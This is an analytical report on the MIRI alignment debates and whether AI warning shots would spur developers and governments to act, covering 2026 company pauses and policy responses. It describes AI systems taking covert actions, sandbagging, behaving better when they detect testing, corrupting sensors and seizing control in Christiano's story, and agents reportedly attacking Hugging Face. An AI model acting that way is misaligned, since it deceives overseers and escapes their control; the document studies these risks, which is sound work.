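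This is a good example of a precursor failure leading to an improvement, but it is an easy case because anybody can notice that the tests are gone. It is much weaker evidence about a model that learns to write tests that are a little too easy.

### When every repair works

*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Christiano published several months before the MIRI conversations, describes a series of successful repairs that ends in disaster. In the story, machine learning runs most of the economy, and people can no longer judge its work except by results.

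The early failures are easy to recognize. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the messages from it so that everything looks fine.

People fix each of these failures quite easily. They give the adviser a large penalty if its client later discovers a fraud, train the factory on corrected accounts, and check the city with satellites. The AI systems learn that an early report is only a clue to their actual goal, which includes nothing looking suspicious a year later. When drones later begin to steal, kidnap and extort, new rules make them traceable to somebody, and the attacks stop.

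These repairs do help. The client stops losing money to frauds, and the city becomes safer. But every repair extends the same instruction, to make sure that nobody ever finds a problem. People add more cameras and auditors, and AI builds and runs most of them. At first some AI watchdogs can explain why a particular change is dangerous, and people act on the explanations. Later nobody can tell the real warnings from the bogus ones, and people grow numb to both.

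In the end, machines break into the sensors or destroy them, seize the data centres, and stop or kill anyone who might interfere, and none of this appears in any report. Experts aren't especially surprised, because they had known for a while that they could improve the sensors only by thinking of new ways things might go wrong, and that they were far too slow at this to keep up with the automated world around them.

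Yudkowsky had the same worry. In a message he added after the November conversations with Shah, he argued that people make systematic errors when they rate an AI's actions. An AI that learned exactly how they rate actions would learn those errors too, and would find that it could score higher by manipulating people or seizing control of the ratings. He concluded that learning this perfectly would kill everyone. Christiano's machines learn almost perfectly to make things look good to a carefully assisted human judge, with the same result.

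The man who expected the most from early failures also wrote a detailed story about how people could learn the wrong lesson from all of them. The story takes place over about three years, after the world has become rather strange. He thought it would be much less frightening over a longer period, mainly because people would have time to solve the problems. He also left out almost all of the alignment research that people would be doing in the meantime with help from powerful AI. The story is therefore a weak guide to what will happen, but it gives a good reason not to judge a repair by whether the complaints stop.

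### A repair under test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of how far one repair carries over to other situations. "Scheming" here means secretly pursuing aims that the developers didn't intend. The researchers measured what they called covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on a test on purpose. These are a broader category than scheming and easier to observe.

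The researchers' fix was deliberative alignment, in which developers teach a model written principles and train it to reason about them before it acts. They then tested the model in situations quite unlike those in its training. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% of the time after it.

A thirtyfold fall in covert actions in unfamiliar situations is evidence for Christiano's and Shah's side, because a fragile patch of the sort Yudkowsky expected might have worked only on cases that resembled the training. The remaining 0.4% rate would still matter in a system that people use constantly. At that rate, 1,000 independent opportunities would give a 98% chance of at least one covert action. But the researchers had chosen situations that might provoke such actions, so the rate in ordinary use could be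 very different.

The harder problem was that the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them. The researchers found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they think they are being tested, and more when they don't. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the fall in covert actions.

Suppose the training only taught the model to recognise 97% of tests and behave perfectly in them, without changing what it does when it doesn't recognise a test. The model would still take covert actions in 13% of the remaining 3%, which is 0.39% of all tests. Nobody has shown that anything so extreme happened, but it would have produced the same headline figure.

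The study also didn't examine a model that was already trying to deceive its trainers, which is the case Yudkowsky worried about most. It shows that developers can greatly reduce a visible fault, and that the reduction can extend well beyond the training examples. It is still unknown how much of the reduction would remain if the model were sure nobody was watching.

Developers could use several repairs together, so that one may work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) assume that every alignment technique may fail in some conditions, and ask whether the techniques fail independently or in the same conditions. Three safeguards that each miss one dangerous act in ten will all miss only one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same acts.

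An AI that can recognise tests is a likely cause of shared mistakes, because training on its behaviour, searching for inputs that make it misbehave and checking it before release could all fail if it behaves differently whenever it notices one of them. Tools for inspecting the inside of the network depend less on how the AI chooses to behave, which is a better reason to want them than Yudkowsky acknowledged. But an AI doesn't always behave better when it knows it is being tested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have done so because of a test's scorer.

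## Would governments and companies act on a visible failure?

Developers who can't repair a dangerous AI can still switch it off and stop building stronger ones, and governments can force them to. In his 2018 essay, Christiano expected incredibly powerful AI to emerge in a world where crazy things were already happening, "and probably everyone is already freaking out".

In a discussion of takeoff speeds with Christiano on 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky replied with the example of Covid-19. The pandemic alarmed everybody, he said, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept to its leisurely pace, and rich countries that had most of the vaccines they needed weren't rushing to build more factories. He thought Christiano was picturing a world full of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Politicians reacted in their own ways, he said,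 and in their meetings they didn't even discuss what an effective altruist would do immediately. He added that it is pleasant to imagine an event that proves you right and suddenly makes all your favourite policies possible.

A warning could fail to help because governments don't react, because they do the wrong thing, or because a careful developer does the right thing while a less careful one carries on. Yudkowsky made all three claims at one time or another. The distinction matters because better evidence of danger might persuade a government that is ignoring the problem, but it won't help a company that already wants to stop and is afraid of its competitors.

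### "They don't"

Earlier the same day, in their conversation on AI capability gains, Ngo had asked Yudkowsky how he expected governments to respond to AI. Yudkowsky objected that he couldn't know that in any detail, but said he was sceptical of happy predictions that seemed to come from "some alternate nicer political universe" with a completely different response to Covid-19.

His simplest guess was that governments wouldn't react. He expected them to prepare for AGI, before it killed anybody, about as well as they had prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis before any mortgages defaulted. He thought there was more than a 50% chance that any single government, such as the American or British one, wouldn't react, but he wasn't sure the chance was that high for all governments together. Perhaps two governments somewhere would arrange a talk between cabinet officials.

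If governments did react, he expected them to do exactly the wrong thing in some specific way nobody could predict. Early in the pandemic, the FDA stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests in case some gave bad results. Tests from the federal Centers for Disease Control were already giving bad results, and the shortage of testing was about to do much more harm.

The best example of government cooperation he could find was the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders and avoided steps that might lead to a full nuclear exchange. He took this as the upper limit of what governments could achieve together, and doubted they could still achieve it. He said that if Washington and Moscow didn't already have a hotline, they would not be able to set one up now.

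Ngo thought the pandemic also supported a different lesson, that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of large harm. Yudkowsky called this "absurdly, absurdly optimistic". He said it didn't fit the ban on hospital tests, and that if it were right, governments would have banned gain-of-function research worldwide, which they hadn't. In this research, scientists give pathogens new abilities in order to study them. Ngo replied that he was pointing out that Yudkowsky seemed to choose the pessimistic interpretation each time, and that the lesson wasn't his main prediction. He asked what could have led anyone to forecast the lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't forecast them or even realised they were an option.

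This was Ngo's best point. Someone who expected governments to do nothing, or something perverse, would not have predicted the lockdowns, which were the most drastic thing most governments had done in decades. But governments imposed them when many people were already dying and would keep dying until somebody acted. After an AI warning shot, the immediate harm may be over within days, and a government that does nothing will see nothing get worse for a while. The lockdowns are therefore better evidence of how governments behave during a slow disaster than after a near miss.

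Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about governments partly because they disagreed about takeoff. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's upper limit would still apply after a decade that had brought a century's worth of change and made people ten times richer. As Soares summarised it, Ngo expected the important politics to happen after a decade like that and a couple of warning shots, while Yudkowsky expected it to happen "the day after tomorrow", with realistic chatbots in place of the warning shots.

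### What Washington and Beijing would have to do

Ngo wrote down his hopes on 25 September, in the document that became *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He ranked past efforts by "competent power", a rough mixture of how seriously decision-makers took a problem and how able they were to deal with it. From least to most, he listed the bans on chemical and biological weapons, Covid-19, nuclear non-proliferation, the International Space Station, climate change, the Apollo programme and the two world wars. He then guessed how much competent power three AI policies would need, and called the guesses "wild speculations".

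| What the US and China would do | Effort that Ngo thought it needed |
|---|---|
| Stop any other country from becoming a leader in AI | Banning chemical and biological weapons |
| Enforce a ban on AI above a certain level of autonomy | Fighting climate change |
| Start a joint AGI project in good faith | The Apollo programme |

Ngo thought governments and society would likely put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into Covid-19. He thought it plausible, but not likely, that they would match the effort on climate change. On his scale, a Covid-level effort would be enough to keep other countries from leading in AI, but not enough for the ban or the joint project. He wrote at the end of the document that the levels of effort required were too high to justify his initial optimism.

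He was counting on "compelling examples of misalignment" to accumulate and make the arguments for alignment much stronger. He thought that finding and publicising them would be a particularly effective form of advocacy, and that people should prepare for it. He had no strong opinion about how compelling the worst examples before a catastrophe would be. He also believed that problems get easier to understand and solve as they come closer, and he used this to explain why so many past predictions of doom had failed.

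Yudkowsky thought governments would act only if popular and elite opinion of AI changed completely, and he said that wasn't going to happen. Countries banned chemical weapons because people found them awful, everyone saw a common interest in eliminating them, and nobody was making a fortune from the equipment. AI is easier to build and far more profitable. He compared banning it to banning advanced metal-forging to stop anyone getting ahead of the United States and China in making aeroplanes. He thought stopping other countries from developing AI would take an effort close to that of the First World War, including credible threats of military action against former allies.

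He was also surprised by Ngo's ordering. A joint project needs only two governments to agree, so he thought it should be easier than a policy that they must also impose on everybody else.

Carl Shulman mostly discussed whether a ban could work, rather than what would make a government want one. He agreed that AI would be much harder to ban than chemical weapons, which had little military use and which some countries have used even after the ban. He said the ban on biological weapons had "failed completely", because the Soviet Union built the largest bioweapons programme in history after agreeing to it. But he pointed out that the most advanced chips all come from one supply chain, which depends on a single maker of lithography machines, the Dutch company ASML. He guessed that if the world lost ASML and its suppliers, it would fail to rebuild them in two years but succeed in ten.

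Yudkowsky changed his mind a little. He accepted that the supply chain might let governments lock down AI chips with an effort on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second, though he worried that other countries would copy it. This is the most useful part of the discussion for anyone hoping for a warning, because two or three governments could control the chips within months of being frightened.

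Such control would weaken as algorithms became more efficient. In his next conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that algorithms had become 44 times as efficient over seven years. At that rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 230 of the same chips in seven years (this report's arithmetic). Yudkowsky thought governments might keep control for those seven years if AGI were otherwise like a nuclear weapon, but might have to control individual GPUs after a change as big as the arrival of deep learning.

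### Nuclear weapons and germ weapons

In the same conversation, Ngo said that a Yudkowsky of the 1930s would have dismissed the real history of nuclear weapons as "insanely optimistic". He would have predicted from the trends that, thirty years after the first bomb, people could build one in the back yard and no government would be competent enough to stop them. Ngo admitted that he couldn't have given a convincing answer at the time.

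Yudkowsky accepted that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but he thought this was for reasons that don't apply to AI. Nobody gains from starting a global nuclear war. Many countries can't mine uranium, and centrifuges were hard to build outside the most developed ones. Most importantly, bombs don't produce "streams of gold" that grow as you turn the bombs up, until at some unpredictable setting they ignite the atmosphere. Ngo objected that nuclear power is somewhat like a stream of gold. Yudkowsky answered that nuclear plants resemble narrow AI, since a country can get richer by building more of them without coming any closer to an unmarked point of no return.

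Warnings are much less persuasive when nobody knows what level of AI capability would be catastrophic. A company that has survived a serious incident can tell itself that the next level will probably be survivable too, and it will earn more money at that level. By contrast, nobody had to guess after Hiroshima what a nuclear weapon would do to a city.

Ngo hoped that as people learned how AGI worked, they would find more ways to control it, as they had once they understood uranium enrichment. Yudkowsky didn't think complicated things were generally easier for governments to control, and he pointed out that countries had known specifics about biological weapons when they wrote the treaty that failed. Shulman explained that this treaty had no verification provisions because the great powers didn't care much about the weapons, while the nuclear and chemical agreements had provisions that worked.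 He said the AI equivalent would be for countries to sign "a nice unenforced statement of AI safety principles" and go on building AGI dangerously without admitting it. Yudkowsky found this extremely plausible.

In the emails that open their log, Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky discussed why Shah was the more optimistic of the two. One reason was a more modest hope: he expected "some coordination to not do the most risky things". A few companies could do this without a treaty if they agreed on which things were the riskiest.

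### The trial run

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, used the response to Covid-19 as evidence of how governments would respond to an AI disaster. The pandemic had killed millions of people, and governments still hadn't banned gain-of-function research. He linked to a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to show that the work was continuing. He thought a ban ought to be easy compared with anything similar for AI, because public money pays for much of this research and hardly anybody profits from it. If governments couldn't coordinate on that after the pandemic, he saw little reason to expect better of them after a smaller disaster with AI.

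He considered two objections. The first was that governments might not need to do as much about AI as he supposed. The second was that governments could respond better if their sensible advisers were more senior. He had some sympathy with the second, but he doubted that more senior advisers would make much difference.

A more important weakness in the comparison is that nobody has established whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. A government that believed the virus came from animals could see the pandemic as a warning about animal markets and disease surveillance, but had no particular reason to stop laboratory experiments. There was far less doubt about the source of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

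The history of gain-of-function research is also more mixed than one year's inaction suggests. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function studies. The pause lasted until December 2017. In May 2025, President Trump signed an order that halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Minor accidents led to a pause within months, while the pandemic led to one after five years, and neither pause applied to other countries. These pauses were better than nothing, but a response that takes five years would be useless in a fast takeoff and of little use in a slow one.

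Some commenters on *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* wondered whether anybody had really tried to persuade the government. They discussed meeting the NIH's director about the grant, or becoming reviewers for the agency. One asked whether anyone was building grassroots support for pandemic preparedness, and another replied that they knew of nobody working on it "really seriously". A campaign group formerly called No More Pandemics had paused its operations. If few people have asked a government to act, its failure to do so is weak evidence that it couldn't be persuaded. *Preparing for a warning shot* similarly argues that almost nobody is working on what to do if an AI warning comes, although one now looks more likely than the early arguments assumed.

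*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, as an example of a shock that did prompt action. Americans already knew that Soviet science was advancing, but they remained complacent until the satellite was overhead. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. This is good evidence that a visible event can make a government act when reports have not. But the example is worrying for AI, because the Americans reacted by trying to advance faster themselves. An incident that shows how powerful AI has become might also lead governments to speed up its development, especially if the AI belongs to another country.

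Gwern Branwen raised a different doubt, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Writing about Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that alarmed its users in 2023, he argued that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, so what one person calls a warning shot another will call a minor bug that is easy to patch. A larger incident is harder to dismiss this way, but the people whom a reaction would burden still have a reason to call it a bug.

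### The companies in 2026

*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, states that as of August 2025 no government had yet produced anything close to a serious response. An adviser on AI policy said that members of Congress mostly didn't believe the companies' claims to be working on superintelligence. A year later, the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic gave everyone something more definite to react to.

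The companies acted first. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run and restarted it on 28 August. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

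In September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests revealed a problem that the public had not yet seen.

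These pauses are strong evidence against the idea that companies will always carry on regardless. But they are consistent with the story Yudkowsky told Shah, in which developers recognise the danger and stop, then discover that they have no fix. The August pauses ended within weeks, and outsiders can't tell from the dates whether OpenAI spent that time removing a cause or adding better safeguards.

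Some of the pauses also carry a risk like the one in Yudkowsky's story about the FDA. The models had done their damage during evaluations, so pausing the evaluations made sense. If the pause lasts, developers will know less about what their models can do.

### The rival who carries on

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that if the developers who saw the danger didn't go ahead, "somebody else will proceed anyways". Anthropic wrote this worry into its own rules in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its promise to pause if it didn't have adequate safeguards, and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

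Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the problem again on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment. The choice is understandable, since a company can let in evaluators without falling behind but can't coordinate by itself.

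Other developers kept going. Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down, although he also said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, two days after news that OpenAI had shelved its own. Google restricted access at first, and a company that releases a model isn't necessarily less careful than one that pauses. Still, each week of OpenAI's pause gave its competitors time to catch up. Shah's prediction looks right so far in a weak sense. Several companies held back particular systems, but each did so mostly on its own.

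### The governments in 2026

President Trump refused to slow AI down. He said the country was not going to put on the brakes, and a few days later, on 29 September, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. That day, he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord in which the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it.

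After a summit with Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September that the US and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the industry.

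| Reaction | Did an incident prompt it? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August | Yes | No, OpenAI could end it at will |
| Anthropic's pause | Probably; it followed the company's disclosure of three break-ins | No |
| OpenAI's pause in September | Yes, though reports differ on which | No |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No, internal tests did | No |
| Amodei's essay and the promise of evaluators | Not clearly | No |
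| US–China channel and dialogue | Not clearly | Not on any developer |
| White House accord | Not clearly | No |
| Hawley's inquiry | Yes | No |
| FTC investigation | No; Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack | Not yet, but it could lead to enforcement |

By early October, none of the responses clearly prompted by an incident had placed a legal duty on a developer. The only response that might soon do so had begun for other reasons.

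Taken literally, Yudkowsky's "They don't" was too pessimistic. He had imagined a talk between two cabinet officials, and the matter reached two presidents. The incident channel even resembles the hotline he thought governments could no longer install, though it has been announced and is not yet working. But he actually forecast that governments would prepare no better than they had for pandemics before 2020. By then nearly every country had signed the legally binding International Health Regulations, and many had stockpiles and written plans. A voluntary accord and a dialogue are not clearly better preparation than that.

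Shulman's guess has held up better than anyone else's. Six companies signed the White House accord, a set of principles that nobody can enforce, and most of them kept building. The accord is between those companies and a president, though, whereas Shulman was thinking of a treaty between countries.

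## What each participant conceded and where each placed the disagreement

The arguments about governments also shifted Ngo's view. In a comment dated 12 November 2021, near the end of Shah and Yudkowsky's log, he wrote that the debate had moved him "about 15% of the way" towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard it would be to coordinate. He had already written in September that his policies would need too much effort to justify his initial optimism.

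Few concessions in the logs are explicit. Participants often corrected their idea of what someone else believed, which is different from changing their own view. They also left many points because it was late or someone was tired, so leaving a point doesn't show that anyone conceded it.

### Ngo's doubts about abstractions

Ngo changed his view much less on how intelligence works. He didn't find Yudkowsky's core intuitions "too implausible", but he thought Yudkowsky relied on them far more than was justified.

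Ngo and Yudkowsky had briefly seemed closer to agreement on 14 September, when Ngo asked how likely Yudkowsky thought it was that a "miracle" would save humanity. Ngo had taken the word to mean an event with a negligible chance of happening, while Yudkowsky meant a favourable surprise that people should be ready to use. Yudkowsky put the chance below 10%, largely because people seemed so unprepared to use one. Ngo then said he was "significantly less confident" about how much they disagreed, at least about AI cognition. A warning shot that led to good decisions would presumably count as one of these surprises, so Yudkowsky's low estimate partly reflects how prepared he thought people were, which they could change.

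Yudkowsky still saw a disagreement, telling Ngo, "There is something forbidden in my model that is not forbidden in yours." He thought Ngo was hoping for a lucky break involving "consequentialism", Yudkowsky's word for choosing actions by their outcomes. Ngo partly agreed, but said he had in mind a broad range of ways Yudkowsky might be wrong about consequentialism.

In public comments that Bensinger copied into the log with Shah, Yudkowsky wrote that his idea was more like probability theory than Newton's theory of gravity. He argued that trust in probability theory doesn't rest on its having predicted a new planet, and that people should ask whether the case in front of them really fits the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. Without a full explanation, he wanted impressive advance predictions as evidence that consequentialism was a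 well-defined concept and not just a suggestive metaphor. He compared himself to someone who hears the investor George Soros say that his theory of reflexivity predicts some event, but can't tell whether the theory is definite enough to predict anything.

The need for precursor failures depends on how solid Yudkowsky's abstraction is. If it is as solid as he thinks, people can work out how a strong AI will behave without waiting for a weak one to misbehave, but if it is looser, weak systems are some of the best evidence available. Ngo doubted that more debate would settle the question. He suggested that people try to reason from Yudkowsky's perspective well enough to derive his conclusions themselves, and look for clearer explanations along the way.

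Ngo and Yudkowsky also came close to connecting their political disagreement with their technical one. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky ruled out the US and China "deeply cooperating on AI before it's caused any disasters". Yudkowsky agreed, since nothing like it had ever happened, but wondered whether this lay behind their other disagreements, because they differed about what an AGI would have to do for the world to survive. A fairly weak and safe AI may be enough if governments can hold everyone else back; otherwise, somebody needs an AI strong enough for a pivotal act.

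Soares named nearly the same point as one of the cruxes that day. He asked whether "non-scary cognition" could end the period of danger, or whether having it for a long time would at least teach people how to align the scary kind.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky learned from each other

In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano had argued that if the world can end out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should appear out of nowhere too. His "main update" late on 14 September was learning that Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to prevent such products from appearing suddenly. This removed Christiano's most convenient test, because money was his only general measure of whether people cared about a technology. Since Yudkowsky didn't expect such products, their absence shouldn't reassure anyone who finds his view plausible.

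Another reason Yudkowsky gave was that the AI that ends the world might be the first to keep improving as people add computing power, the first to master whatever makes intelligence general, or the first to pass the point where self-improvement sustains itself. Christiano agreed that this was the real disagreement. He called these models "bonkers" and said he would love to bet on them, but he saw few differences between his and Yudkowsky's predictions about what would happen beforehand. He accepted that a crux might have no observable consequences, as long as Yudkowsky then stopped claiming credit for good predictions.

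In the comments he also wrote that it had been "particularly bad" of him to claim the high ground if the two of them were going to agree to disagree. He said he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's views, including people being surprisingly unreasonable, but saw significantly more evidence against them.

Yudkowsky suspected that all the talk of GDP was "probably concealing some kind of important crux", and the next afternoon he suggested something that may be it. The investor Peter Thiel argues that innovation depends on believing in secrets, things people could find out but few yet know. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's essay assumed a world without secrets about AGI, where nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. This is a better statement of the crux than GDP, and it bears directly on precursor failures, because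 if the key path is a secret, hardly anyone will build the weaker systems along it.

Yudkowsky called it "very plausibly true" that AI would still be weaker than humans when it first became general, as Christiano had argued. He denied only that such a system, given a hundred times more computing power, would then take at least five years to get anywhere interesting. A weak general AI could fail without killing everyone, so he was granting that a system capable of a smaller failure might exist, though perhaps not for long.

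He said that 10% growth from AI would look like Christiano's forecast coming true, so the two agreed that such growth would count as evidence, though it has not happened.

Earlier on 14 September, Yudkowsky had told Ngo about a mistake he made in his 2008 debate with Hanson. He had concentrated on AI that improves itself and missed a more boring route to powerful AI through vastly more computing power. He still thought he had been right about self-improvement, but "other things were also true", and they happened first. He said it was plausible that he was wrong about other things in similar ways, and reasonable to suspect another surprising revolution before AGI.

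Ngo thought the possibility of such a revolution should also make Yudkowsky less sure about consequentialism. Yudkowsky answered that it is reasonable to expect a surprise, but expecting one with the particular benefits you need is like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball matched. This is a fair answer to anyone counting on a specific kind of warning, but the possibility of an unpredictable revolution should still make Yudkowsky less confident.

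When Yudkowsky wrote that a smaller event beforehand "would not surprise me at all", he was talking about the attacks of 11 September 2001. About AI, he conceded that day only that a weaker system would have a small version of the trait, not that it would cause a visible accident. On 6 November he came closer to conceding an accident, when he told Shah a story about an AI caught manipulating people and called it a "vaguely plausible rough scenario".

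### Shah's changing list of cruxes

Shah began by agreeing with a great deal. In the newsletter summary that he sent round on 6 November, he noted his "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that plans with a very large impact require it, and that developers will end up building AI that makes such plans. He then gave three reasons for being more optimistic than Yudkowsky:

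1. Some methods don't solve alignment but do raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes deadly. For example, an AI that only states its plans has to fool the people who carry them out. Such methods might hold until AI is strong enough for a pivotal act.
2. AI might acquire good enough aims without much work on alignment.
3. People would coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest things.

He called the first two only "non-trivially probable", but if, for example, each of the three had an independent 30% chance of being enough to save the world, there would be a 66% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.7³). They are unlikely to be independent, though, because the first two probably fail together if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes.

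That may be why, on 7 November, the difficulty of alignment seemed to Shah a bigger crux than the other he named, whether countries could plausibly coordinate worldwide. He also gave the difficulty of alignment as the reason he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI could help with alignment research.

Soares was unsure about this last diagnosis. As he understood Yudkowsky's view, using AI to make neural networks more transparent "was always the plan" and didn't address the problems that worried Yudkowsky. Shah might know what those problems were and think them easy, in which case "alignment difficulty" was a good name for the crux, but he might also be thinking of different problems. Soares said he would move towards Shah's diagnosis if Shah could describe the problems Yudkowsky had in mind, and why transparency does little about them, in a way Yudkowsky would accept.

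Shah tried this later in the day. In his summary, the main problem was getting an AI to care about the intended goal, because even perfect training on that goal might produce an AI with a different goal that happened to match it during training. Opaque networks, competition and a fast takeoff would make this harder, since people would have very little time with a good understanding of their situation. Soares called the summary "Passable" but said it left out, for example, the AI's tendency "to kill you on the first real try if you get it wrong". He didn't say whether he now accepted Shah's diagnosis.

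Less than an hour later, Shah suggested that this missing piece could be the crux, and separated the two claims that "first try" might combine. He had been most puzzled by how confident Yudkowsky and Soares were of doom. He usually agreed that guaranteeing safety would require solving each problem they raised, but he didn't agree that leaving one unsolved made death almost certain. Yudkowsky granted that early failures teach people something, but neither he nor Shah said how much people would need to learn.

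On 13 November, Shah suggested another possible source of the disagreement: whether arguments about an AI's internal mechanisms are more or less trustworthy than arguments about what its training selects for. He left that question for later. He also said he would be very pessimistic if three things were true: superintelligence is coming soon, it pursues the wrong goal by default, and nobody has a realistic way to prevent that. He doubted the second and third.

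His cruxes are more alike than they look, because most of them concern how far people can trust evidence from AI that is too weak to kill them. The optimists need to know the same thing about precursor failures.

In his one comment in this log, Jaan Tallinn said he had learned that Yudkowsky meant "corrigible" to describe an AI that has finished improving itself, not just a program that doesn't resist its developers while they are still working on it. By that definition, a long record of accepting repairs doesn't make an AI corrigible.

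### What Christiano granted in June 2022

Christiano opened *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* with 19 points of agreement. Several of them concern warnings.

Christiano wrote that catastrophically risky AI could plausibly exist soon, and that there probably won't be a strong consensus about this until such systems already pose a meaningful existential risk each year. "There is not necessarily any 'fire alarm,'" he added. Even with a consensus, he saw a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way, and he called it wishful thinking to answer a story of doom with "we wouldn't let that happen". In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very large stakes. Covid, which Yudkowsky kept using as an example against him and Ngo, had made him less confident.

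He granted that there was a good chance a catastrophe would look like an abrupt "coup", in which AI systems permanently disempower humans, who have little opportunity to resist. He thought the change from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisable world would probably take years rather than decades, with a real chance that it would take months.

In conceding these points, Christiano gave up much of what people usually hope for from a warning shot. He did not claim that an alarming event would produce agreement, that agreement would produce good policy, or that the final failure would build up slowly enough for people to fight back. He did maintain that researchers can learn a lot about alignment from experiments and from failures before the first critical try. So his disagreement with Yudkowsky about precursor failures is mostly about how much people can learn beforehand and whether those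 lessons will still hold for a much stronger AI.

Another of his agreements limits this claim. He wrote that people usually settle hard arguments about method by having their failures "thrown in our face", but that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Some of the highest-level questions will therefore depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. This is consistent with his optimism about experiments, because evidence can be available to anyone who looks even when a company can make money without looking. On this view, a precursor failure is more useful as data for researchers than as a way to alarm the public.

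Christiano thought that persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but much more likely than Yudkowsky thought survival was overall. He also suggested that aligned AI could reduce the danger by "convincingly demonstrating the risk posed by unaligned AI", which would give people something like a warning shot without an accident. He stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so they are better evidence of what he believed than of whether he was right. In a comment from the same time, he put the risk of losing control in this way closer to 20% than to 99.99%.

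### The explicit concessions

The table contains only points that a participant accepted in their own words.

| Who | What they accepted | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | He had overlooked a more boring route to powerful AI | Ngo and Yudkowsky, 14 September 2021 |
| Yudkowsky | Weaker AI will have part of the dangerous trait first | Yudkowsky and Christiano, 14 September 2021 |
| Yudkowsky | AI will very plausibly be weaker than humans when it first becomes general | The same log and day |
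| Christiano | The real disagreement leads to few different predictions beforehand | The same log and day |
| Ngo | His AI policies need too much effort to justify his initial optimism | *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, 25 September 2021 |
| Shah | Plans with a very large impact require dangerous reasoning, and developers will build AI that does it | Shah and Yudkowsky, 6 November 2021 |
| Shah | People die if the first superintelligence they can't control is misaligned | The same log, 7 November 2021 |
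| Yudkowsky | Early failures teach people something | The same log and day |
| Ngo | Coordination is harder than he had thought | The same log, 12 November 2021 |
| Christiano | There may be no fire alarm, the world may respond badly, and a takeover could be abrupt | *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, June 2022 |

Yudkowsky conceded points mostly about the first step, whether weaker systems show the danger, while Christiano and Ngo did so mostly about the fourth, whether institutions act. Each side conceded most where the other's case was strongest. Their positions changed least on the third step, whether developers can fix the problems they see.

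### Points nobody settled

The participants dropped the following questions or left them without an agreed answer:

- **Would measurements show that general intelligence is close?** Christiano asked whether graphs of performance against model size would look distinctive near the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky asked in return whether transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, had made such graphs jump, and Christiano said not really. Yudkowsky then said the dangerous AI might show no big jump on existing tasks and improve much faster on less popular ones. They went to bed soon afterwards.
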